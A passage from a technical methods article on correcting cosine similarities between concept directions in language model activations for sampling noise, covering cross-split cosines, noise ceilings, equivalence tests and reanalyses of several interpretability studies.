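Multiplying only vectors from separate parts of the data removes the shared-error term. Divide the examples into halves $A$ and $B$, using the same division for both directions. In each half, compute the unnormalized mean differences $a$ and $b$ for the two concepts or layers. This gives four vectors, $a_A$, $a_B$, $b_A$ and $b_B$. The cross-split cosine is

$$\widehat{\cos}_{\times} = \frac{\tfrac12\,(a_A\cdot b_B+a_B\cdot b_A)}{\sqrt{(a_A\cdot a_B)(b_A\cdot b_B)}}.$$

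For example, let the true differences be $(2,0,0,0)$ and $(0,2,0,0)$, which are perpendicular. Both directions have the error $(0,0,1,0)$ in half $A$ and $(0,0,0,1)$ in half $B$:

| | Half A | Half B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction a | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Direction b | (0, 2, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0, 1) | (0, 2, 0.5, 0.5) |

The averages have a cosine of $0.5/4.5 = 0.11$. The split-half cosine of each direction is 0.8, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.89, so the standard correction gives 0.125. The cross-split cosine is 0, the true value, because $a_A\cdot b_B$ and $a_B\cdot b_A$ are both 0.

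Each inner product in the formula is unbiased because the errors in halves $A$ and $B$ are independent and average to zero. The expected value of $a_A\cdot b_B$ is therefore $\delta_a\cdot\delta_b$. The expected value of $a_A\cdot a_B$ is $\lVert\delta_a\rVert^2$, whereas noise makes the squared length of a single estimate too large on average.

The ratio is only approximately unbiased, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. If $a_A\cdot a_B$ varies between samples by 20% of its mean, the average of $1/\sqrt{a_A\cdot a_B}$ is about 1.5% too high. The bias grows quickly as the data become noisier. The cosine is again undefined if the product in the denominator is negative.

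A single division into halves also wastes information. Averaging each inner product over many divisions before taking the ratio makes the estimate steadier. With $n$ matched pairs, there is an exact shortcut. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the activation differences of pair $i$ for the two directions, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ their averages. The average inner product over all combinations of different pairs is

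$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\cdot b_j = \frac{n^2\,\bar a\cdot\bar b-\sum_i a_i\cdot b_i}{n(n-1)}.$$

Replacing $b$ with $a$ gives the squared length for the denominator. No random splitting is necessary. If four pairs share a topic, each $a_i$ should be the average for a whole topic, so that no product combines two messages on the same topic.

### Cross-validated distances in neuroscience

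Neuroscientists use the same idea to measure how different two patterns of brain activity are. Noise makes the ordinary distance between two measured patterns positive even when the true patterns are identical. Cross-validated distances, which Walther and colleagues examined in 2016, multiply the difference between the patterns in one part of the recordings by the difference in another part. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* explains that such estimates scatter symmetrically around 0 when the true distance is 0.

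Schütt and colleagues point out that the bias in ordinary distances can differ between pairs of conditions when some conditions are noisier than others or some measurements are correlated. The distances can then show structure that comes from the experiment's design. A table of cosines between many concepts has the same problem if only some of the concepts share examples.

Each product in the denominator of the cross-split cosine is a squared cross-validated distance between two class averages. The numerator resembles a calculation in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, which tests whether the brain's activity patterns for different fingers stay the same over time. The study multiplies the difference between two fingers' patterns in one session by the corresponding difference in another. The product is large only if the difference keeps its direction. *Cortical changes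 during the learning of sequences of simultaneous finger presses* sums the products over all pairs of different recording runs, which is similar to the shortcut for matched pairs.

The amputation study also multiplies by the inverse of the noise covariance. This step changes the cosine being estimated, so a researcher who wants an ordinary cosine should leave it out.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) uses a more closely related correction to compare how two observers, such as a model and a brain, judge the same stimuli. It divides the geometric mean of the correlations between observers across splits by the geometric mean of the correlations within each observer. The proof that this recovers the true correlation assumes that one observer's noise is uncorrelated with the signals and with the other observer's noise. For cosines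 near zero, an ordinary average in the numerator is safer than a geometric mean because the two cross-half products often have opposite signs.

The cross-split cosine also avoids the need for the Spearman–Brown formula, because its numerator and denominator both multiply estimates from different halves and so refer to the same amount of data. This makes it more suitable for fitted probes, for which that formula can fail badly.

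### Translated texts in the sentiment study

Said and colleagues compared directions from native Hausa and Yoruba messages with directions from three other sources: human translations of English messages, machine translations of the same English messages, and native messages translated into English and back by machine. The comparisons cover fifteen combinations of model, language and token choice. For each, they calculated the noise ceiling $\sqrt{R_1R_2}$ as a reference value. Dividing the published cosines by these values gives the disattenuated cosines:

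| Source compared with native writing | Median cosine | Median disattenuated cosine | Cosines above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation from English | 0.338 | 0.75 | 1 of 14 |
| Machine translation from English | 0.398 | 0.74 | 1 of 15 |
| Translation into English and back | 0.756 | 1.26 | 15 of 15 |

One comparison with human translation has no reference value because a reliability was negative.

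Human translations seem further from native writing than machine translations do before the correction, but the two are about equally far after it. Human translations had the lowest split-half agreement of the four sources in fourteen of the fifteen combinations, so greater noise can explain their lower cosines.

For the back-translated texts, the disattenuated cosines range from 1.06 to 1.78, almost certainly because the two directions share errors. A back-translated message keeps the subject and much of the content of the original, including accidental differences between the pleased and annoyed versions, so the two directions deviate from their targets in similar ways. Chance alone is a poor explanation, because all fifteen values are on the same side of the reference and nine of the fifteen intervals for the difference exclude zero. However, the fifteen comparisons reuse the same texts,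 so they are not independent.

The limit on shared errors determines which of these comparisons are still informative. For Hausa in Gemma 4 E4B at the last token, the disattenuated cosine is 1.08 and shared errors can account for at most 0.17 of it, so the true cosine is at least 0.91 if the estimated reliabilities are correct. For Yoruba in Gemma 4 12B, the disattenuated cosine is 1.78, but shared errors could account for as much as 2.44, so the comparison gives no information about the true cosine.

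Human and machine translations cover the same topics as the native messages, so their errors may overlap with those of native writing too. Positive overlap would raise their cosines, so the true directions could differ more than the medians of 0.75 and 0.74 indicate. Translation isn't the only possible cause of the difference, because different people wrote the native and the English messages, and each group's habits can be part of its direction.

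### Comparing concepts and reading a ceiling

With 1,036 concepts, some pairs of directions are bound to be close. In Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found a cosine of 0.943 between the warmth–coldness and empathy–indifference directions, compared with a median of 0.163 between warmth and all the other concepts. To test whether such neighbours are distinct, they split each concept's stories into two halves, each with 500 stories per pole. They then measured the cosine between a concept's direction from one half and the nearest other concept's direction from the other half, so that noise shared by stories in the same half could not raise it. They also corrected each direction's agreement with itself for the full set of stories.

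They then converted both cosines to sines, which makes small angles easier to compare. The cosine of 0.943 between warmth and empathy corresponds to a sine of 0.33. For a typical concept, the split-half cosine of 0.994 to 0.995 implies a full-sample value of about 0.997, or a sine of 0.07 to 0.08. Warmth and empathy are therefore more than four times as far apart as two estimates of one typical concept. In all three models, every concept's separation from its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times its estimated noise.

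This is strong evidence that the directions are not duplicates, at least for stories of this kind, but they might not stay distinct if the stories changed. Scherbakov and colleagues compared directions computed from stories written by two different language models. The median cosine for the same concept was 0.865 to 0.873, which is a sine of about 0.5, so changing the writer typically moved a direction further than the distance between warmth and empathy. The change may have moved neighbouring concepts in the same way, leaving them just as far apart, but we can't tell from the split-half noise.

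*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* uses split-half values as a ceiling but does not divide by them. The study examines how models represent the costs of diagnostic errors. One direction captures the change in activations when a prompt describes a missed diabetes case as 20 times as costly as a false alarm, compared with twice as costly. Another captures the same change with the two errors swapped. The directions should point in opposite ways if a model represents which error became worse, and should coincide if it represents only the larger number.

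In Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine stayed close to the split-half ceiling through the first 30 layers and then fell to about 0.8. Without the ceiling, a cosine slightly below 1 in the early layers might look like a real difference. But the comparison could miss a small real difference. The ceiling comes from half-samples, while each of the two directions uses the whole training set, and both directions use the same patients. The additional data and shared errors both raise the measured cosine relative to the ceiling. This hardly affects the main finding that the directions mostly agree, since a representation of which error is worse would give a clearly negative cosine.

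### Does the correction count real content as error?

Johnson (1950), in *Test Reliability and Correction for Attenuation*, argued that researchers should not use split-half reliabilities in Spearman's formula. Two halves of a test may measure slightly different things, which Johnson called specificity. Specificity lowers the agreement between the halves, so the correction treats it as error. But Johnson found no tendency for it to lower the correlation between two different tests. The formula therefore corrects for a reduction that did not occur, and the corrected correlation is too high.

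For concept directions, the force of this objection depends on whether the two directions share the specific content. Take the earlier example of ten speakers with 80 clips each. The true difference has a squared length of 100, the speakers' peculiarities add 20, and variation between clips adds 2.5. Suppose that two directions come from the same speakers but different clips, and that each speaker's peculiarities affect both directions equally. The methods then give these expected values:

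| True cosine | Measured cosine | Corrected, reliability from splitting speakers | Corrected, reliability from splitting clips | Cross-split by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0 |

The value of 1.20 is Johnson's overcorrection. Splitting by speaker counts the speakers' peculiarities as error, although they did not lower the measured cosine. Splitting by clip avoids this when the true directions are identical, but when they are perpendicular it counts the speakers' shared peculiarities as similarity between the concepts. The cross-split cosine is right in both cases because its numerator, like its denominator, multiplies only vectors from different speakers. If the two directions came from different speakers, the peculiarities would lower the measured cosine, and it would be correct to count them as error.

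The reliability estimate can also be inaccurate. Maier and colleagues derived formulas for four estimators of the noise ceiling in brain recordings, including the split-half method with the Spearman–Brown correction, and found that existing methods underestimate the ceiling in different settings. For example, when the reproducible response varies between repetitions, an estimator based on the variance across repetitions underestimates the squared ceiling by an amount proportional to this variation and to $1/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of repetitions. Dividing by a ceiling that is too low makes the corrected value too high.

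With weak signals, the bias can go the other way. Researchers often set negative reliability estimates to zero, which removes the estimates that are too low by chance but keeps those that are too high. The average ceiling is then too high, and dividing by it corrects too little. According to Maier and colleagues, the error then shrinks only with the fourth root of the recording's length, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Their analysis concerns correlations between brain responses and predictions, and nobody has derived the corresponding errors for concept directions.

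How researchers form the halves can matter as much as the formula. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Reliability of Neural Population Codes*, measured how well the pattern of distances between brain responses reproduced within a recording session. In mice, mixing early and late trials in both halves gave a correlation about 0.027 higher than putting early trials in one half and late trials in the other. That is a large difference for recordings whose average reliability was 0.04. Language models don't drift during recording, but the first and second parts of a prompt set can differ in a similar way, for example if different people wrote them.

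### Biases that remain after the correction

Correcting for sampling noise does not remove the bias from regularization or from a different target. The disattenuated cosine and the cross-split cosine both estimate the cosine that the chosen procedure would give if its random errors averaged out. In the earlier example of ridge LDA with one penalty at two layers, the layers differed only in scale, but the targets had a cosine of 0.85. A perfect noise correction would therefore return 0.85 instead of 1.

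For a fitted probe, the expected dot product of weight vectors from independent halves is the dot product of their average weight vectors. The cross-split cosine therefore compares the average probes at that penalty and half-sample size, and doesn't measure how far those averages are from the unpenalized target. Nor does the correction remove differences between the targets of a difference of means and a logistic probe, which can differ even with unlimited data. Similarly, correcting the cosine between another direction and the Yoruba direction that reproduced message length would give a better estimate for message length but no information about sentiment.

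## Deciding whether a direction changes between layers

A noise correction can't repair a mismatch between two estimators, so interpreting a low cosine between layers starts before anyone computes the cosine.

### The steps in order

1. Fix the estimator and the preprocessing. The difference of means is the safest choice. A fitted probe needs a common scale at both layers and a range of penalties. The prompts and the token position should be the same at both layers.
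2. Measure the split-half cosine at each of the two layers. If it can't be told apart from zero at either layer, stop, because the data can't settle the question.
3. Compute the cross-split cosine, dividing the prompts in the same way at both layers.
4. Put an interval on it by deleting one topic, speaker or other group at a time from both layers at once.
5. Compare the interval with 1. If it lies entirely below 1, the two target directions probably differ. If it contains 1, the data are compatible with no change and perhaps also with a large one.

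It is best to choose the two layers in advance or using separate prompts. Henry applied an automatic layer-selection rule to each half of the prompts separately, and the two halves gave the same layer in only 55.2% of 134 combinations of model and concept.

For a fixed set of prompts, the mean differences at layers 10 and 20 contain no measurement error, since running the model again gives the same two vectors. A low cosine between them shows that the difference between these pleased and annoyed messages changed, but other messages might not show the same change. For example, if the pleased messages happen to mention food more often, the layers may transform the food component without changing the sentiment component.

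### The same cosine in two models

Suppose a researcher has 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics. To keep shared errors out, the researcher takes the layer 10 difference from one half of the topics and the layer 20 difference from the other half. Averaged over many divisions, the cosine is 0.60 in two different models, P and Q:

| Quantity | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the estimate at layer 10 | 100 | 100 |
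| Squared length of the estimate at layer 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Inner product between layers, separate halves | 120 | 120 |
| Cosine between layers | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Inner product between halves at layer 10 | 45 | 95 |
| Inner product between halves at layer 20 | 320 | 380 |
| Split-half cosine at layers 10 and 20 | 0.45 and 0.80 | 0.95 and 0.95 |
| Cross-split cosine | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Jackknife standard error | 0.08 | 0.03 |
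| 95% interval | 0.83 to 1.17 | 0.57 to 0.69 |

In model P, the denominator of the cross-split cosine is $\sqrt{45\times320} = 120$, the same as the inner product between the layers. The cross-split cosine is therefore 1, and noise explains the whole drop from 1 to 0.60. Most of the drop comes from layer 10, where more than half of the estimate's squared length is error. In model Q, the denominator is $\sqrt{95\times380} = 190$, so the cross-split cosine is $120/190 = 0.63$ and the two true differences are about 51 degrees apart. The intervals extend 2.06 standard errors to each side, the value from Student's $t$ distribution for 25 topics.

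The same inner products show how the difference changed in model Q. The layer 20 difference contains the layer 10 difference multiplied by $120/95 = 1.26$. This part accounts for about 152 of the layer 20 difference's squared length of 380, and the other 228 is perpendicular to the layer 10 difference. The layers in between kept the original difference, lengthened it by about a quarter, and added a perpendicular component about one and a half times as long as the original. "The direction rotated" is geometrically accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the old direction had disappeared, which a multiplier near 0 would suggest.

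### Concept directions in 29 models

Henry's study is the broadest published comparison of this kind. It covers 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation, sarcasm, deception and urgency, in 29 base models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each concept has 250 contrast pairs, except one with 249. The texts are paragraphs of roughly 150 to 350 tokens, written by 14 language models. Henry took the activation at the last token and computed the difference of means separately at every layer.

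He compared directions at the two ends of a depth segment, a stretch of layers that Henry defines in *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) from the separation between the classes:

$$S(\ell) = \frac{\lVert\bar h_+-\bar h_-\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_++\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_-)}}.$$

Each segment surrounds a peak of this curve and ends at the low points on either side, or at the first or last layer. The segments cover the model's full depth, and a concept has an average of 2.21 segments per model. For each segment, Henry took the absolute cosine between the directions at its first and last layers. He averaged these values over a concept's segments, then over all 493 combinations of model and concept.

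The mean cosine was 0.285. It was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4%. Model averages ranged from 0.103 for GPT-2 to 0.489 for Qwen2.5-3B. To gauge noise, Henry split each concept's pairs in half and compared the directions from the two halves at one layer. In seven models the average split-half cosine was between 0.966 and 0.975, with a mean of 0.970. He concluded that the low cosines are a property of the representation.

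Henry measured the split-half cosine of 0.970 at the layer of best separation. The noise formula makes reliability depend on $nS^2$, where $S = \rho/\sqrt d$ is the measured separation per dimension, so the direction should be most reliable at the peak of the curve and least reliable at the low points that bound a segment. He acknowledges that the entry layer is noisier, that he did not measure its split-half cosine, and that the comparison with 0.970 therefore somewhat overstates the case.

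One can calculate how unreliable the entry layer would have to be for noise to explain everything. Assume independent errors, identical true directions and a split-half cosine of 0.970 at the exit layer. The Spearman–Brown formula turns 0.970 into a full-sample reliability of 0.985. The expected cosine is then 0.285 if

$$R_{\text{entry}} = \frac{0.285^2}{0.985} = 0.082,$$

which corresponds to a split-half cosine of $0.082/(2-0.082) = 0.043$. For less extreme values, noise explains only part of the drop. The exit layer may also be less reliable than the peak, so the last column assumes the same split-half cosine at both ends.

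| Split-half cosine at the entry layer | Corrected cosine, exit layer at 0.970 | Corrected cosine, exit layer as noisy as entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.10 | 0.67 | above 1 |
| 0.04 | about 1 | above 1 |

If the direction estimates at both layers were equally noisy, a split-half cosine of 0.17 would be enough to explain the result without any change in the true direction.

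A split-half cosine of 0.04 at the entry layer would require a separation there about 27 times smaller than at the peak. That seems unlikely for a segment that starts in the middle of a model, but more plausible for the first segment of each concept, which starts at the first layer. The last token of a paragraph is probably a punctuation mark, and after one layer its activation may contain little about the paragraph's tone. Noise alone therefore probably doesn't explain the average over all segments, but it could explain much of the drop in some of them. The published figures are as compatible with a true cosine of 0.5 as with one of 0.3.

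Henry used the same pairs at every layer, so the errors are also not independent. Shared errors normally raise the cosine, so the reliabilities would have to be even lower for noise to bring it down to 0.285. Henry points out that the missing check can be done with stored data, without running the model again.

The value also depends on the length of the segments. Across segments, the cosine correlated at −0.53 with the number of layers spanned, as one would expect if directions drift with depth. A detector that divides the same curve into more segments would therefore measure less rotation in the same models. Henry used his software's default settings and did not test others. Weighting every segment equally, instead of every combination of model and concept, raises the mean from 0.285 to 0.342.

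The largest change between two neighbouring layers is less sensitive to segment length (correlation −0.07). It averaged 0.380, or a cosine of 0.62. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream and therefore much of their sampling error, so a drop this large between them is harder to attribute to noise than a drop across a whole segment. But the largest of several steps is more likely to be one that noise has exaggerated.

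Taking absolute values hides reversals, because a direction that turned by 180 degrees would have an absolute cosine of 1. It also prevents positive and negative values from cancelling in the average. Henry takes absolute values because the sign depends on the labelling, but here the labels are the same at both layers, so a negative cosine would be informative.

Henry also tested whether a direction settles at the end of its segment by comparing it with the direction at the next layer. The mean cosine was 0.906 over 1,091 segments. But 493 of these segments ended at the model's last layer, which has no next layer, so the direction was compared with itself and the cosine was 1 by construction. Without these segments, the mean was 0.828.

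Removing a concept's direction reduced the separation at the last layer by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction, which confirms that the directions matter at the layers where Henry measured them. The interventions don't confirm that the point where rotation stops is special. Removing directions just after each segment worked better than removing them at the peaks in 341 of 493 cases, but it worked better than removing them at control layers matched for depth and number in only 263 of 493, which is close to chance. Henry withdrew an earlier claim based on a control that removed the direction at only one layer.

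### A model that needs more examples

Split-half values were high except in gemma-2-2b, which had a value of 0.760, but its concepts were still easy to detect. In a companion study that Henry cites, a probe trained on half of the pairs classified the other half with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.999, depending on the concept.

An earlier version of Henry's paper attributed Gemma-2's unusual results to its architecture, which alternates between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the whole text. He withdrew this explanation because results from an unreliable direction can't support it. Removing the estimated direction from gemma-2-2b left the concept about as detectable as before, with AUROC going from 0.948 to 0.95. The same procedure in GPT-2 lowered AUROC from 0.995 to 0.64.

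Henry's new explanation is that Gemma-2 spreads each contrast over more dimensions. The participation ratio of its paired differences is 20 to 78, compared with 3 to 14 in other model families. This can't be the whole explanation, because spreading the same total variance over more dimensions doesn't change the expected split-half cosine. The total variance must also be larger relative to the mean difference. If the participation ratio includes the mean difference, a weak mean difference would both raise the ratio and lower the split-half cosine.

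The practical conclusion doesn't depend on the cause. Henry reports a fit of the expected cosine between directions from two samples of $n$ pairs:

$$\cos(n) = \frac{1}{1+c/n}.$$

The constant $c$ was about 49 for a typical concept in gemma-2-2b and 3.3 in GPT-2. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 takes $19c$ pairs, or about 930 in gemma-2-2b and 63 in GPT-2. Among concepts with correct labels, the slowest to converge, including deception and authorization, were projected to need 1,272 to 1,486 pairs. A study that uses 250 pairs for every model therefore estimates directions more precisely in some models than in others, and this alone can make the models appear to differ.

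Even in gemma-2-2b, where the split-half value was 0.760, that much noise would not explain the drop between layers. The value implies a full-sample reliability of 0.86, while the average cosine between the ends of a segment was 0.372. As in the other models, the reliability of the directions at those ends is still unknown.

### Risk-taking directions at different depths

In their risk-taking study, Kocielnik and colleagues measured how the similarity between versions of a direction declines with the distance between layers. They built each direction at every second layer in the middle of four chat models with 28 to 34 layers. The absolute cosine between two versions of the same direction was about 0.5 for layers two apart and near chance for layers eight apart. This held in all four models and in every family of directions.

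The analysis of depth doesn't include a split-half cosine for each layer, and several of the directions come from so few texts that their reliability could well be low. One contrasts two instructions, each read over eight rounds of a card game. Another contrasts 16 game boards on which the model chose high numbers with 16 on which it chose low ones.

If the true direction is the same at every layer and the sampling errors are unrelated or positively related, the expected cosine between two layers is at least $\sqrt{R_1R_2}$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are their reliabilities. Noise alone could then explain a cosine of 0.5 between nearby layers if their reliabilities were 0.5 or less. Explaining a cosine near 0 between layers eight apart would require more noise, with a reliability near 0 in at least one of them.

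Such low reliability is hard to reconcile with the steering results. Adding the directions built from the model's own choices shifted its play by a median of 42 times the standard deviation for random directions, and a vector made only of noise should act like a random one. But a direction can also steer the model because of the wording of its few source texts. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed components related to wording and quantities from the directions built from task instructions, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. Most likely, much of the change over eight layers is real, but the amount over two layers is unknown.

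Unlike the others, one direction had a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.5 even across a gap of 14 to 16 layers. It came from 120 responses per pole that the model wrote while playing a risk-seeking or cautious character, with activations averaged over the tokens of each response. The model may represent this contrast more consistently across layers. Averaging over many tokens may also have reduced the noise, or shifted the estimate toward a direction that varies less between layers. A split-half cosine at each layer would help separate these explanations.

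To compare two different directions, Kocielnik and colleagues take the cosine within each layer and then average the cosines. Averaging each direction over layers first would combine nearly perpendicular vectors, whether the decline comes from noise or from the model. In their data, the two methods differed by a factor of about eight.

### Each condition needs its own reference

Henry applied a noise reference from one layer to directions at other layers. Varshney compared refusal directions before and after quantization and measured the reference separately in each version. The quantized versions were simulated 8-bit (INT8) and 4-bit (INT4) copies, and all directions came from the same prompts.

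| Version | Cosine with the full-precision direction | Split-half cosine within the version |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 0.9999 | 0.9827 |
| INT4 | 0.9647 | 0.9803 |

The same divisions of the prompts gave a split-half cosine of 0.9825 within the full-precision model. This value may not hold for the quantized model, because quantization can add noise. Rounding the weights changes each prompt's activation by a different amount. The part of the change that is the same for all prompts cancels in a difference of means, but the part that varies between prompts adds estimation error that only the quantized model has.

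If the split-half cosine in the INT4 model had been 0.95, for example, noise in that model's estimate could have explained a cosine of 0.9647 with the full-precision direction. Comparing 0.9647 with 0.9825 would still have suggested that the direction had changed. The measured split-half cosine of 0.9803 rules out noise as the explanation, because quantization made the estimate only slightly noisier.

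Varshney uses a margin of two standard deviations over splits, so the detection threshold for INT4 is $0.9803-2\times0.0052 = 0.9699$. The INT4 cosine of 0.9647 is below this threshold, so Varshney concludes that the direction rotated. The INT8 cosine is far above its reference, and Varshney detected no change.

This rule tends to miss changes rather than report false ones, because the reference comes from separate half-samples, while the measured cosine compares full-sample directions that share most of their error.

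The limit on shared errors given earlier bounds the size of the INT4 change. The split-half values correspond to reliabilities of about 0.99, and dividing the measured cosine by them gives a corrected cosine of 0.974. Shared errors can change this by at most 0.009, so the true cosine is between about 0.964 and 0.983, which corresponds to an angle of 10 to 15 degrees. This range doesn't include the uncertainty in the measured values.

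### No detected change and equivalence

Varshney calls the INT8 result "no detected movement" rather than preservation because the rule can't detect a drop of less than about 0.01 below its reference. Failing to detect a change is informative only if the study could have detected one. In model P above, the cross-split cosine was exactly 1.00, but the interval reached down to 0.83, so the true directions could still be 34 degrees apart. With fewer topics, the interval would be wider and the study even less likely to detect a change.

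To claim that two directions are the same for practical purposes, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which assumes that they differ meaningfully unless the data show otherwise. Before seeing the result, the researcher chooses the lowest cosine that would still count as practically the same. The usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), checks both a lower and an upper limit, but a true cosine can't exceed 1, so only the lower test is needed here. The directions count as equivalent at the 5% level if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the cosine is above the chosen minimum.

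Suppose the margin is a cosine of 0.95, or about 18 degrees, and the study has 25 topics. These are four possible results:

| Cross-split cosine | Standard error | Two-sided 95% interval | One-sided lower limit | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.83 to 1.17 | 0.86 | Undecided |
| 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.96 to 1.04 | 0.97 | Equivalent within the margin |
| 0.98 | 0.005 | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.97 | Changed, but by less than the margin |
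| 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.57 to 0.69 | 0.58 | Changed by more than the margin |

The third result shows that a cosine can differ from 1 without the change being important. With enough data, the directions at almost any two layers will differ detectably, since each layer adds something to the residual stream. The margin should therefore depend on how the direction will be used. A researcher who wants to steer at layer 20 with the direction from layer 10 could measure how much the steering effect weakens as the cosine falls, and set the margin where the loss becomes unacceptable.

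The conclusions also depend on the interval being accurate. A researcher can check its coverage by simulating activations with the class means and scatter measured at the two layers, setting the true cosine to a known value, and counting how often the interval contains that value.

For INT8, the data support a stronger statement than Varshney's rule allows. If the true cosine were 0.99 and both reliabilities were 0.991, even completely shared errors would give an expected cosine of only

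$$0.991\times0.99+0.009 = 0.990.$$

The measured value was 0.9999, so a change of that size is very unlikely. A formal claim of equivalence would still need an interval and a margin chosen in advance.

### What a paper should report

A true cosine of 1 doesn't guarantee that a probe will work in the second condition, because the cosine doesn't depend on offsets or lengths. Varshney simulated a probe whose scores all shifted by the same amount. The ranking of the examples did not change, so the AUROC stayed at 0.804, but accuracy at the original threshold fell from 74% to 55%. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When the component along the probe's direction shrank instead, refitting the threshold recovered only 17% to 37%. Plotting the new scores against the old ones distinguishes the two problems, because a shift changes the intercept of the fitted line, while shrinkage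 lowers its slope.

For a comparison between layers, readers need the following to judge a cosine:

- the estimator, the token position, any scaling and the penalty at each layer, along with how the researcher chose the layers;
- the number of examples per class, the number of independent topics or speakers, the dimension $d$ and the class separation at each layer, from which readers can calculate $\kappa$ for a difference of means;
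- the split-half cosine at each of the layers compared, with the size of the halves and the unit of splitting;
- the ordinary cosine with its sign, and whether both directions come from the same examples;
- the cross-split cosine, with the inner products behind it, so that readers can tell an added component from a lost one;
- the interval, the unit deleted or resampled, and whether the procedure repeated the choice of layers;
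- for a claim that nothing changed, the equivalence margin and when the researcher chose it;
- for a result of "no change detected", the smallest change that the study could have detected.
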